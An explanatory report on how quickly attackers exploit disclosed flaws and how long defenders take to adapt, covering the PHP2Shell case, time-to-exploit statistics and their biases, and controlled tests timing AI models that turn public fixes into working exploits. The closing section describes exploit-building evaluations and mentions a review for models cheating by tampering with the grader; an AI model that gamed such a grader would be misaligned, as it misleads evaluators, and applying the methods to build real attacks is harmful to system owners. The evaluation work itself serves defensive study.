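# Measuring how long defenders take to adapt when AI makes attack variants cheap

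## What is being timed: attacks, variants and defences

Defenders of computer systems mostly respond to attacks or to flaws that researchers report. Somebody writes a fix or a filter, which then has to reach the machines that need it. This takes anywhere from hours to years, and it protects people only because attackers need time too. AI systems that write and rewrite attack code reduce the time attackers need. If a new version of an attack costs cents and takes minutes, can defenders still respond quickly enough to protect anyone?

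The adaptation time, T, is the interval from the first use of an attack to a working defence being in place on the systems concerned. The rework time, R, is how long the attacker needs to produce a version that gets past that defence. If the attacker starts on the next version as soon as the defence is in place, the systems are exposed for T, then protected for R, then exposed again, so the protected share of the time is R/(T + R). With T at three days and R at thirty, that share is 91 percent. With R at ten minutes it is about 0.2 percent, and cutting T to one hour raises it only to 14 percent. This rough calculation assumes that each defence stops exactly one version of the attack, which is roughly true of a narrow filter but quite wrong for a repaired flaw. A case from October 2026 involved both a narrow filter and a repaired flaw.

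### The running example: PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of websites, according to an estimate by the security firm Wiz cited in CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released four new versions to fix two bugs in the language's own code, which were soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either bug let someone without an account run code on the server, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

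Each mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Their identifiers in a public register, called CVE numbers, are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The new PHP versions contain the patch, the changed code that removes the flaw. A patch helps a server only once somebody installs it there.

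A detection rule, or signature, is a pattern that security software matches to recognise an attack. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for many websites, turned on such rules by default for its customers before the public disclosure. The rules block requests that look like attempts to exploit the flaw, but do not fix the flaw itself.

Then there are known-exploited lists, catalogues of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. The best known belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Federal civilian agencies must deal with every entry by a set date, and many other organisations use the list to decide what to patch first. Beardsley, in *KEVology*, draws on experience as CISA's section chief for the list and gives four conditions for an entry:

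- The flaw has a CVE number.
- A reasonable remedy exists.
- CISA has evidence of exploitation, its own or from channels it trusts.
- The software matters to US federal civilian interests.

A flaw under attack with no remedy can therefore stay off CISA's list for a while, so counts of exploited flaws based on that list can miss it. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list that does not require a remedy, and it sometimes lists a flaw before CISA does. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that CISA added both PHP flaws on Monday 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday to act.

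By then attackers had known about the flaws for at least nine days. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity shortly after the patches. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, and an N-day is one they use after the fix is public. PHP2Shell was a zero-day until the patches came out on 21 October, when it became an N-day.

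That reading depends on counting attempts. On the evening of 21 October, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that the available reports did not establish how many attempts, if any, had succeeded. Good evidence of success came on 24 October, when Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity reported that attackers had gained control of several honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to be attacked. The first attack came four days before the patch if an attempt is enough, but three days after it if only a confirmed success counts, so the choice of definition also changes the label.

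React2Shell, a flaw in the React web-development library, is a cleaner example of an N-day. According to SonicWall, the finder reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025. Meta disclosed and fixed it on 3 December, and Cyble reports that attackers linked to China were using it within hours. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed a working public exploit on the afternoon of 4 December. CISA listed the flaw on the morning of 5 December.

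### New exploits and new variants

AI makes two different things cheaper, and discussions of AI and hacking often run them together.

One is a new exploit for a published flaw. The patch is public, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the old code can see roughly where the mistake was. An attacker who uses that to build a working exploit before a server's owner installs the patch can break in. If the fix is complete, a patched server is immune to every exploit for that flaw, so in the arithmetic above R has no limit and the covered share climbs towards 100 percent. When exploits are easy to produce, the defender needs a shorter T, but goes through it once per flaw.

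A new variant is an altered version of an existing attack that does the same thing but looks different. The attacker keeps the same target and changes whatever the detection rule matches on. Often no vulnerability is involved. A malicious program sent by email works because an employee opens it, and no vendor can ship a patch for that. The defender has to detect the program instead, and may have to repeat that work for every variant. Looser rules catch more variants, but they also raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless activity that a defence wrongly flags, and few businesses will keep a filter that blocks their own customers.

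On 27 October Cloudflare (2026) invited security researchers to get past its PHP rules in a public contest. By 29 October the web developer Deniz (2026) had reported in *php2shell* that someone had succeeded. The rework time against those rules was therefore at most two days for a motivated crowd with the flaw already public. One contest is weak evidence, and Deniz doesn't report how many hours the bypass took or what part AI played in it. The winning entry threatened only servers that relied on the rules alone, and didn't affect those already running PHP 8.5.12.

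### Six events in the life of a vulnerability

Timing any of this requires agreed start and end points. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses a six-event model by Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring. The definitions below follow CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*.

| Event | Meaning | PHP2Shell, 2026 | React2Shell, 2025 |
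|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | The maker knows of the flaw, however it found out | One flaw surfaced in 2024; alarm over both in August 2026 | 29 November |
| Fix ready | The maker has a fix that owners could install | By 21 October | By 3 December |
| Fix deployed | The fix is running on live systems | Different for every server | Different for every server |
| Public aware | Public information about the flaw exists | 20 October, through a leak | 3 December |
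| Exploit public | Published material lets others reproduce the attack | Claims from 21 October, of uneven quality | 4 December |
| Attacks begin | Somebody has evidence of real attacks | Attempts 17 October, confirmed successes 24 October | Within hours of disclosure |

CERT/CC treats closely related events as separate. Attackers can use a private exploit for months without it ever becoming public, and a published exploit may never be used. A fix can be ready long before anybody deploys it. Customers who install the software themselves, as with PHP, must learn about the fix before they can deploy it. A vendor that runs the software for its customers can deploy the fix as soon as it is ready, without the public knowing about it first.

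CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* examines the order of six events in the disclosure of a vulnerability. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but a vendor cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that does not exist. Those two constraints alone leave 120 orders. Ideally, the vendor learns of the flaw first, and owners install the fix before any exploits or attacks appear. Householder and Spring compare how often events occur in the desired order with how often they would by chance. If a pair of events would fall in the right order with frequency f by chance, and the observed frequency is g, the skill is (g − f)/(1 − f). For example, a pair that would be in the right order half the time by chance, but is in that order 80 percent of the time, scores 0.6. The score ignores the time between events, so a fix that arrives an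 hour before the first attack counts the same as one that arrives a year before. Measuring whether defenders are keeping up as attackers speed up requires those times.

Four intervals cover the ground.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | On the PHP2Shell timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to attack (time to exploit) | Public aware; some studies start from the patch | Attacks begin | 20 October back to 17 October: −3 days, or −4 from the patch |
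| Patch release to installation | Fix ready and public | Fix deployed | 21 October to each server's own date |
| New variant to detection rule | First use of the variant | A rule that catches it | Began between 27 and 29 October, when a contestant beat Cloudflare's rules |
| Break-in to discovery (dwell time) | Attack on one particular network | Its owner finds the intruder | No publicly confirmed victim by 27 October to date it from |

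Only the first two intervals run between CERT/CC's own events. An older model, by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, included the release of antivirus signatures. CERT/CC dropped that event because it was modelling disclosure and did not need to track day-to-day security operations. The omission does little harm for a flaw that owners can patch, but releasing signatures is the defender's main response to variants, so data built around CVE numbers will be of little use for measuring how quickly defenders respond to them.

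The public record is uneven even for the events that the model includes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered every dated record they could find for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a public date for disclosure in 98 percent of cases, for an exploit in 36 percent, for a patch in under 16 percent, and for the vendor first hearing of the flaw in none. Organisations hold their own installation dates, which never become public. For nearly two thirds of the vulnerabilities, the "exploitation" date was the day on which a known-exploited list added the entry. That date can only be an upper bound on when exploitation began, as the nine days for PHP2Shell illustrate.

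The starting point is also harder to set in open-source projects, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw in public code without mentioning security, which is known as a silent fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced silent fixes in Java packages. When a silently fixed version is released before the official disclosure, users have no particular reason to update quickly, but anyone can read the repaired code. About 82 percent of vulnerabilities had a fixed release, silent or open, ready at disclosure. For 106 vulnerabilities, disclosure came first and users had nothing to install. If AI makes fixes easy to read, attackers can start work at the silent fix, and a study that starts from disclosure will understate how long they had.

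### Noticing, producing, deploying

Adaptation time has three parts: noticing that an attack is in use, producing a defence, and deploying it. These can overlap, as when PHP's developers were already working on a fix before the first recorded attempt. A US agency that installed the patch on the day of CISA's deadline took twelve days to adapt, four until the patch came out and eight to install it.

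Automated systems do most of the monitoring. Amazon recorded the attempt of 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and honeypots log whatever reaches them. People still do most of the interpretation, and they make mistakes. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruder had got in. Recognising that a known flaw is dangerous can take far longer. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 security audit found one of the two flaws and that nobody acted on it. Serious attention came only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026.

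Writing code accounted for little of the delay in producing the defence. PHP's security team works by consensus, and its members worried that each candidate fix would break existing software or open new problems. Only a handful of people knew that part of the engine well enough, and they had other duties, so work on the fix stalled and restarted over months. A faster code generator would not have settled the argument about which fix to ship. A demonstration that the flaw was exploitable might have, but the team lacked one for a long time. Detection rules are easier to commit to because an operator can withdraw a bad one in minutes.

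The two kinds of defence differ most in deployment. Rules are delivered automatically, as when CrowdSec updates its users' firewalls. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the six events to recorded attack traffic in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, and they also judged that rules reach live systems faster than software updates do. Patches for server software must wait for people to test compatibility, agree a maintenance window or chase a supplier. On 21 October many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it was installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the meantime.

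AI can speed this up as well. Deniz describes how five people, each with a subscription to the AI model Claude, took on a client's 300 or more neglected websites. About a hundred were already fine, another hundred needed a new operating system or server, and the last hundred had old code that needed updating, much of which Claude did. People reviewed and tested every site before switching it, and after 24 hours all the sites were ready for the upgrade. This is one developer's account of work that went well. The client had no reliable inventory, so the team also had to find out by hand which server ran what. Justin Timothy of the consultancy GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organisations with strong security teams patch immediately, and that small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

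## Measuring the time from disclosure to first attack

Estimates of how quickly attackers moved in 2025 range from minus seven to 120 days. The lowest is a mean from *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a median of 5.0 days. The highest is a median from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses VulnCheck's known-exploited list. All three could be correct, because the companies start and stop the count at different events and include different flaws. A change in any of these choices can look like a change in attackers' behavior.

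### Six choices before any number

A measurement that somebody else could repeat needs six decisions:

1. Choose the start event: public disclosure, publication of the CVE record, or release of the patch.
2. Choose the stop event: the first recorded attempt, the first confirmed break-in, the entry on a known-exploited list, or the publication of exploit code.
3. Choose the population, meaning which flaws count and whose evidence of attack is good enough.
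4. Group the flaws by when they became public, not by when attackers first used them.
5. Follow every group for the same length of time, say 90 days, and leave out any group too young to have had it.
6. Report how the delays are spread out, alongside any average.

For most flaws, the delay before the first attack is the same whether it is counted from disclosure or from the patch. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, found that the vendor released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59 percent of cases. When the two dates differ, the gap can be large. Microsoft took five months to patch CVE-2019-0863, a Windows flaw that became public in December 2018. If attackers had first used it a week after disclosure, the delay would be 7 days counted from disclosure and about −140 days counted from the patch.

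Many studies start from the publication date of the CVE record because it is free and easy to look up. Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that this date is an imperfect guide to when a flaw became known. *Zero Day Clock*, the vulnerability historian Jericho's critique of the website of that name, gives an extreme example. CVE-1999-0145 covers a mail-server flaw that became public in 1983. Shorter lags distort the statistics more because they are harder to spot. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and the CVE record appears on 20 March. The true delay is nine days, but the CVE date gives a delay of −10 days, so an ordinary N-day is counted as a zero-day.

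The interval should end at the first attack, but some studies end it when exploit code is published, because that is easier to date. Unit 42 matched 11,079 published exploits to CVE numbers and found that 14 percent came out before the vendor's patch and half within a month after it. These figures measure how fast people publish exploits, which attackers often don't use. Mandiant found no known attack on 72 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had public exploit code, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers quickly used a published exploit for a WordPress payments plug-in. A flaw in Fortinet's firewall software had public exploits and wide press coverage immediately, but attackers took much longer to use it because the device's other protections were hard to work around.

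Exploit code has also become a worse stand-in for the first attack since AI made it easy to write. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. Laboratory tests that time an AI system building an exploit measure a different interval, because they involve no real attack.

The date of the first known attack tends to move earlier as investigators learn more. Oracle customers received extortion emails in September 2025, but Mandiant found evidence of successful break-ins as early as August, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Some zero-days are also added to a year's count later. Google counted 97 for 2023 in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024). The count was 98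 a year later, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and 100 by March 2026 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 count likewise rose from 75 to 78. Google's analysts maintain this list carefully and still make small corrections, so the newest year in any series is the least complete.

Nearly all the published figures cover only the small minority of flaws with a known attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of attacked flaws for every 100 CVE records published, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. The delay among attacked flaws can therefore shrink even as attackers become less likely to ever use a given flaw.

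The mean time from disclosure to first attack can mislead because most delays are short and a few run to years. Metrick and colleagues' sample contained a flaw from 2010 whose first known attack came in 2019, a delay of roughly 3,000 days. In a sample of 60, that one flaw would raise the mean by 50 days but barely change the median. Cyentia, a security data firm, found a similar gap in the time organisations take to fix flaws, with a mean of about 70 days and a median of 20 in one data set. But the median can stay the same while the fastest tenth of attacks gets much faster. Lidestri and Rowe's *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* instead models the whole distribution of each duration with a Weibull curve, a standard shape for waiting times. For most purposes, a table of the share of flaws attacked within a day, a week, a month and a year would be enough.

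### Right truncation

The fourth and fifth steps guard against a bias that can make attacks appear to be speeding up when they are not. Suppose there are an older and a newer group of 100 flaws each, and attackers will eventually use all of them, with identical delays in both groups. In each group, they first use 40 flaws 5 days after disclosure, another 40 after 150 days, and the last 20 after 700 days. A researcher has followed the older group for three years and the newer one for 30 days.

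| | Older group, followed for three years | Newer group, followed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a known attack | 100 | 40 |
| Share of those attacked within 30 days | 40% | 100% |
| Mean delay | 202 days | 5 days |
| Median delay | 150 days | 5 days |
| Attacked within 30 days, out of all 100 | 40 | 40 |

The mean has fallen by 98 percent and the median by 97 percent, although the attackers have done nothing differently. The drop comes from right truncation, which means that slow attacks on recent flaws are missing from the data because they have not happened yet. Using the median does not fix this. The measure in the bottom row does, because it counts attacks within the same 30 days for both groups and divides by every flaw in the group. With real data, the divisor must be all disclosed flaws, since nobody yet knows which of the new ones attackers will use.

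Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* groups flaws the right way, tracking those published to the CVE list in 2019 through the first half of 2020. Attackers had about 18 months to attack the January flaws but only about six to attack the December ones, so a fair comparison between months would have to count only attacks within about six months of each flaw's publication.

Garrity grouped the attacked flaws in VulnCheck's newest data the same way, by the half-year in which their CVE records were published, and marked the recent groups as incomplete. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 had a known attack within 31 days. He compares this with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. On this measure attackers did not speed up, and because the number of CVE records grew steeply over the same period, the share of new flaws attacked within a month fell. Late evidence for 2026 will raise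 the 200 a little.

Grouping flaws by the year of first attack, as VulnCheck does for its headline figures, avoids truncation but introduces a related bias. When disclosures increase, the typical delay drops even if attackers are no faster, because more of the flaws available to attack are new. Suppose attackers first use 80 percent of flaws in the year of disclosure and the other 20 percent a year later. With 100 flaws disclosed every year, a fifth of each year's newly attacked flaws are old ones. If disclosures then double to 200, that year's first attacks fall on 160 new flaws and 20 old ones, so the old share drops to 11 percent. CVE publication rose by 45 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so this bias could plausibly affect recent figures.

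### Mandiant's series

Mandiant's is the longest series from one organisation and the one most often quoted as proof that attackers are accelerating.

| Flaws from | Mean time to exploit | Share attacked as zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| Next period | 44 days | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

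The 58 percent figure comes from Metrick and colleagues' sample, and the shares for 2021 to 2023 come from Information Security Buzz. Mandiant now gives the 63-day figure for 2018 alone, while older accounts give it for 2018 and 2019 together.

These numbers measure time from the patch, though people often describe them as time from disclosure. Metrick and colleagues plotted their delays from the patch date, the 2023 average covers attacks before or after a patch, and Mandiant explains the recent negative figures as attacks that on average preceded the patch. Mandiant included zero-days in every period for which it has described the sample. The recent averages must count them as negative delays, because otherwise the mean could not have fallen below zero. It is less clear that the older averages treated them in exactly the same way.

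So the mean depends on both how quickly attackers use published fixes and what share of the flaws are zero-days. That share rose from 62 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2023. If every zero-day counted as zero days and nothing else had changed, the rise would have cut the mean from 32 days to about 25.

Mandiant has published the spread of delays twice, which provides a separate check on how quickly attackers use published fixes. In Metrick and colleagues' sample, attackers first used 42 percent of the flaws after the patch (N-days). They used 12 percent of the whole sample in the first week and another 15 percent in the rest of the first month, which is 29 percent of the N-days within a week and 64 percent within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports 12 percent of N-days within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. The weekly share is the same and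 the monthly share is slightly lower, but the samples, with about 25 and 41 N-days, are too small for the difference to be meaningful. The two sets of figures show no sign of the acceleration that a fall from 63 days to 5 suggests.

Long delays did become rarer. In earlier years at least a quarter of the flaws took more than six months, and in 2023 only two N-days did. Attackers may have lost interest in old flaws, but the two samples also differ in a way that would produce the same result. Metrick and colleagues included any flaw that attackers first used in 2018 or 2019, however old. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, by matthewnichols (2024), a community manager at Google, covers 138 flaws "disclosed in 2023". It came out in October 2024, so no delay in it can exceed 22 months. That rules out a flaw like the one from 2010, which adds 50 days to the mean of a sample of 60.

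The figures for 2024 and 2025 are means reported without a count of flaws or a measure of spread. A mean of −7 days can't establish that attackers routinely get in before the patch, as Kutscher (2026) concludes from it in *M-Trends 2026*, though they may well do so, given that 70 percent of the 2023 sample were zero-days. The mean would also be −7 if attackers first used nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. The drop from −1 to −7 is also sensitive to a few revised dates. In a sample the size of 2023's, the mean would fall by six days if investigators found that ten campaigns had begun twelve weeks earlier than they thought. Better forensic work therefore lowers the mean, and so does a vendor taking longer to produce a patch. Mandiant's treatment of vague dates raises it. When a source gives only "mid-July", Mandiant's analysts assume the latest plausible day,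 so some first attacks were earlier than the data show.

A high share of zero-days is bad for defenders however quickly attackers exploit N-days. It also makes the series poor evidence of how long an owner has to install a patch once it is out, which is what people usually quote the 5-day figure for.

### VulnCheck's shares and Rapid7's median

VulnCheck reports the share of flaws with evidence of attack on or before the day their CVE records were published, whereas Mandiant reports an average. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in 2025. For these flaws, the share was 28.96 percent, up from 23.6 percent the year before.

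If we treat each year's flaws as a random draw, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the 5.4-point rise a little more than one time in a hundred. The standard error of the difference, the typical size of an error due to limited numbers, is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. With 884 flaws in 2025 and between 700 and 900 in 2024, it comes to 2.1 or 2.2 points, and the rise is about two and a half times that.

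In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.43 percent of 495 flaws, a drop of 5.5 points with a standard error of 2.4. The fall is nearly as statistically significant as the rise was. Both probably happened because the flaws are not a random sample and the list's sources changed, though attackers may have sped up in 2025 and slowed down in 2026. CrowdSec's reports became a source in 2025 and grew fast, and VulnCheck started running its own decoy servers. In 2026 website-publishing software such as WordPress and its plug-ins made up a third of the new entries, more than usual. VulnCheck also issues CVE numbers, and did so for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in 2026. When it issues a number because someone has already seen attacks, the first attack necessarily comes before the CVE record. That could explain at most about two points of the fall. Despite the higher share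 in 2025, Garrity judged that timing had stayed "highly consistent" with 2024.

The full spread of delays is more informative than either year's headline. The counts below come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Delay from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day, or CVE still unpublished | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
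| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The median that Garrity reports fell from 120 days to 80 because flaws more than a year old went from 36 percent of the list in 2025 to 30 percent in 2026. More new CVE records would lower that share even if attackers worked at the same pace. Garrity interprets the drop in the median as faster exploitation, but the share of flaws exploited within a month barely changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The shift from the top row to the second might be real, or it might only mean that CVE records now come out sooner after disclosure.

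The top row is not a count of zero-days, as Garrity says in a footnote. A flaw whose patch, CVE record and first attack all fall on one day is an N-day, even if only by hours. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, about a third of VulnCheck's 256. Their list and Mandiant's are short and concentrate on attacks that investigators have looked into. VulnCheck's list covers 518 vendors and includes many flaws in cameras and website plug-ins, along with flaws first attacked after four years or more. These differences largely explain why zero-days made up 70 percent of Mandiant's 2023 sample, while fewer than 30 percent of VulnCheck's flaws had been attacked by the day of publication.

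Rapid7's median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5 the year before, runs to the day CISA added the flaw to its known-exploited list, not to the first attack. For PHP2Shell, that method would give six days from the leak, while measuring to the first recorded attempt gives minus three. The median therefore depends on CISA's procedures as well as on attackers, and it would fall if CISA's staff processed reports faster.

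Most of the gap between Rapid7's 5 days and VulnCheck's 120 arises because they cover different sets of flaws. Rapid7's analysis centres on newly disclosed flaws of high severity. Removing the 320 flaws that were more than a year old from VulnCheck's 2025 data lowers its median from 120 days to somewhere between one and 31, because 256 of the remaining 564 were attacked by the day of publication and another 80 within a month. Including or excluding old flaws changes the result more than any year-on-year trend in either series.

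Rapid7 also reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more (out of 10) and confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. This count doesn't measure timing, because it would double if attackers used twice as many flaws at the same speed as before.

### The Zero Day Clock

The most dramatic version of the claim appears on a website, the Zero Day Clock, where prominent security figures have signed a call to action. Its chart shows the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years, with a forecast average of one minute in 2028.

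According to an early account of its method, Zero Day Clock took the disclosure date from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's copy of the CVE list with added details. The exploit date was the earliest timestamp from several other sources: CISA's list, VulnCheck's list, a feed of sightings from Luxembourg's incident-response centre, and the creation dates of GitHub pages with proof-of-concept code. Such code demonstrates a flaw but may be no use in an attack. Because the method uses the earliest date, adding a source can shorten a measured delay but never lengthen it, so better coverage of recent years looks like faster attackers. Including GitHub pages also meant that the delay could end on the day somebody uploaded AI-written code that did not run.

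The site later excluded proof-of-concept code from the calculation. By the time Jericho reviewed it, the chart used about 3,500 CVE-exploit pairs from CISA's list, VulnCheck's list and VulnCheck's separate exploit database. Jericho found that the site defined the interval in two ways. On the main page it ended with confirmed exploitation, and on another page it ended when an exploit became available. One definition started the interval at "CVE disclosure" and the other at public disclosure.

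Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, and so has a conflict of interest, but most of the criticisms can be checked without VulnDB. The CVE record does not contain the date a flaw became public, so the Clock starts at the wrong time for an unknown share of its flaws. VulnCheck sells data that include the real disclosure dates, but the Clock does not use them.

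The thin tracking of the early years is a more serious problem. CISA's list did not exist in 2018, and VulnCheck dates from 2021. For many years before that, security companies had written their detection rules to catch attacks in general and had stopped tying them to particular CVE numbers, so most records of early attacks have to be matched to flaws afterward. If attackers used a flaw within a week of its disclosure in 2018, probably nobody entered the date in a catalogue. If they were still using it in 2021, the new catalogues recorded it with a delay of about three years. Flaws from 2018 therefore appear to have been attacked slowly because tracking began late. A typical delay of 2.3 years for that group puts the typical first attack in late 2020 or early 2021, just before the catalogues began. According to a later account on Zero Day Clock, the site excludes years before 2018 because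 they lack systematic tracking. Jericho objects that the same reasoning would exclude several more years.

For 2024 the Clock counted 320 zero-days, while VulnDB counted 89 and Google's latest count is 78. The Clock's count is about four times that of either list, both of which use human analysts. Late CVE records would inflate the Clock's count by making N-days look like zero-days, as in the March example above. Timestamps would also inflate it, because CISA's list gives only a date, which a computer reads as midnight. A flaw published at 3 p.m. and listed the same day therefore appears to have been attacked 15 hours before publication. The Clock's operators acknowledged this problem and now set the time to zero in such cases. Jericho concedes that proving the chart is an artefact would require the site's raw data, and doesn't claim that VulnDB's numbers are exactly right.

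The early method also set all negative delays to zero before taking the yearly median. This makes no difference until more than half the flaws in a year have negative delays. After that, the median stays at zero however long before disclosure the attacks began, while Mandiant's mean continues to fall.

The forecast came from a least-squares fit of the curve a·e^(−b(year − 2018)) to the yearly medians, where a is the delay in 2018 and b the rate of decline. Least squares minimises errors in days. An error of 10 percent is 84 days when the delay is 2.3 years but under four hours when it is 1.6 days, so the early years, which have the worst data, largely decide the shape. An exponential is also always positive, which makes it an odd choice for a delay that is already negative for a quarter of the flaws. An exponential decline would not reach one minute by 2028 either. A steady decline from 2.3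 years to 1.6 days over eight years halves the delay about every eleven months, so two more years would bring it to roughly eight hours. Reaching one minute would require the delay to shrink about 48-fold in each of those two years.

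## Measuring how fast AI turns a published fix into an attack

In a controlled test, the tester gives an AI model a fix that is already public and times how long the model takes to turn it into a working attack. This has to be timed directly because the date of a real attack doesn't show how long the exploit took to build, or whether AI built it.

### How to build a controlled test

The most detailed public example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code in web pages. They then ran tests on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system.

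The inputs should match what an outsider would have when the fix appears. For Firefox, the model received the changed lines of code, the component's name, the severity rating from Mozilla (Firefox's maker), and builds from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for each fix, since it might have revealed the answer. They also withheld the advisory and the private bug report, and cut off internet access so that the model could not look up existing exploits. For Windows, whose source code is secret, the model received the compiled files from before and after the patch, plus Microsoft's short public advisory. All 21 Windows flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended.

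Having both builds let the grader check success automatically. When the model submitted a file meant to trigger the flaw, the grader ran it on each build and accepted it only if the unfixed one crashed and the fixed one didn't. A crash on both would mean the model had hit a different bug. Reproducing the flaw was the first stage and was not yet an attack. To count as a working exploit, the submission had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should never be able to reach, again only on the unfixed build. On Windows, the grader ran the model's program on a fresh machine and checked whether an ordinary account had gained full system privileges. Another AI model then reviewed the attempt for cheating, such as tampering with the grader.

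Checking that an attack uses the intended flaw can change a score considerably. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired flaws that university researchers assembled. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, captured the secret in 226 cases within two hours each, but only 157 of those used the intended flaw. A grader that checked only for the secret would have given a score 44 percent higher, and that score would not have measured the time to exploit a given fix because it included attacks on other flaws.

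Results also depend on the number of attempts, because a model may fail once and succeed on the next run with the same inputs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10 percent, three attempts give a 27 percent chance and fifty give 99.5 percent, so the claim that a model can exploit a flaw means little without the number of attempts. Xiao and colleagues ran three attempts per flaw and capped each at three million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For the three best models, they also ran 50 attempts per flaw at the reproduction stage.

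They timed each attempt from when the model received the task until it declared itself finished or ran out of tokens, and they reported the fastest successful attempt for each flaw. Because each flaw is timed separately, the totals assume that all the attempts run in parallel. Mythos Preview's quickest reproduction took about 12 minutes, and 13 were ready within 40 minutes. Run one after another, 13 reproductions of at least 12 minutes each would have taken more than two and a half hours. Attackers can run attempts in parallel too, so the convention is reasonable, but "eight exploits in 12 hours" is a result for many agents working at once, not for one agent working through a list.

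Costs are the charges for using the model. The useful figure is the cost per success, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts. It is roughly the price of one attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### What Anthropic found

Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws, the last after roughly three hours. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Firefox is open source, and its fixes appear in the public code before users receive them. The median time between public fix and release was 19 days for these 18 flaws, so all eight exploits were ready in less than 3 percent of that time.

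On Windows, Mythos Preview reproduced 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. That time excludes about two hours of automated file preparation. It built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. This average is not a reliable estimate of the cost of exploiting one particular flaw, since three attempts at each flaw produced no full exploit for most of the 21.

Microsoft had rated 14 of those flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. This matters to organisations that use the ratings to decide which patches can wait, although a single full exploit is little evidence that the ratings are wrong in general.

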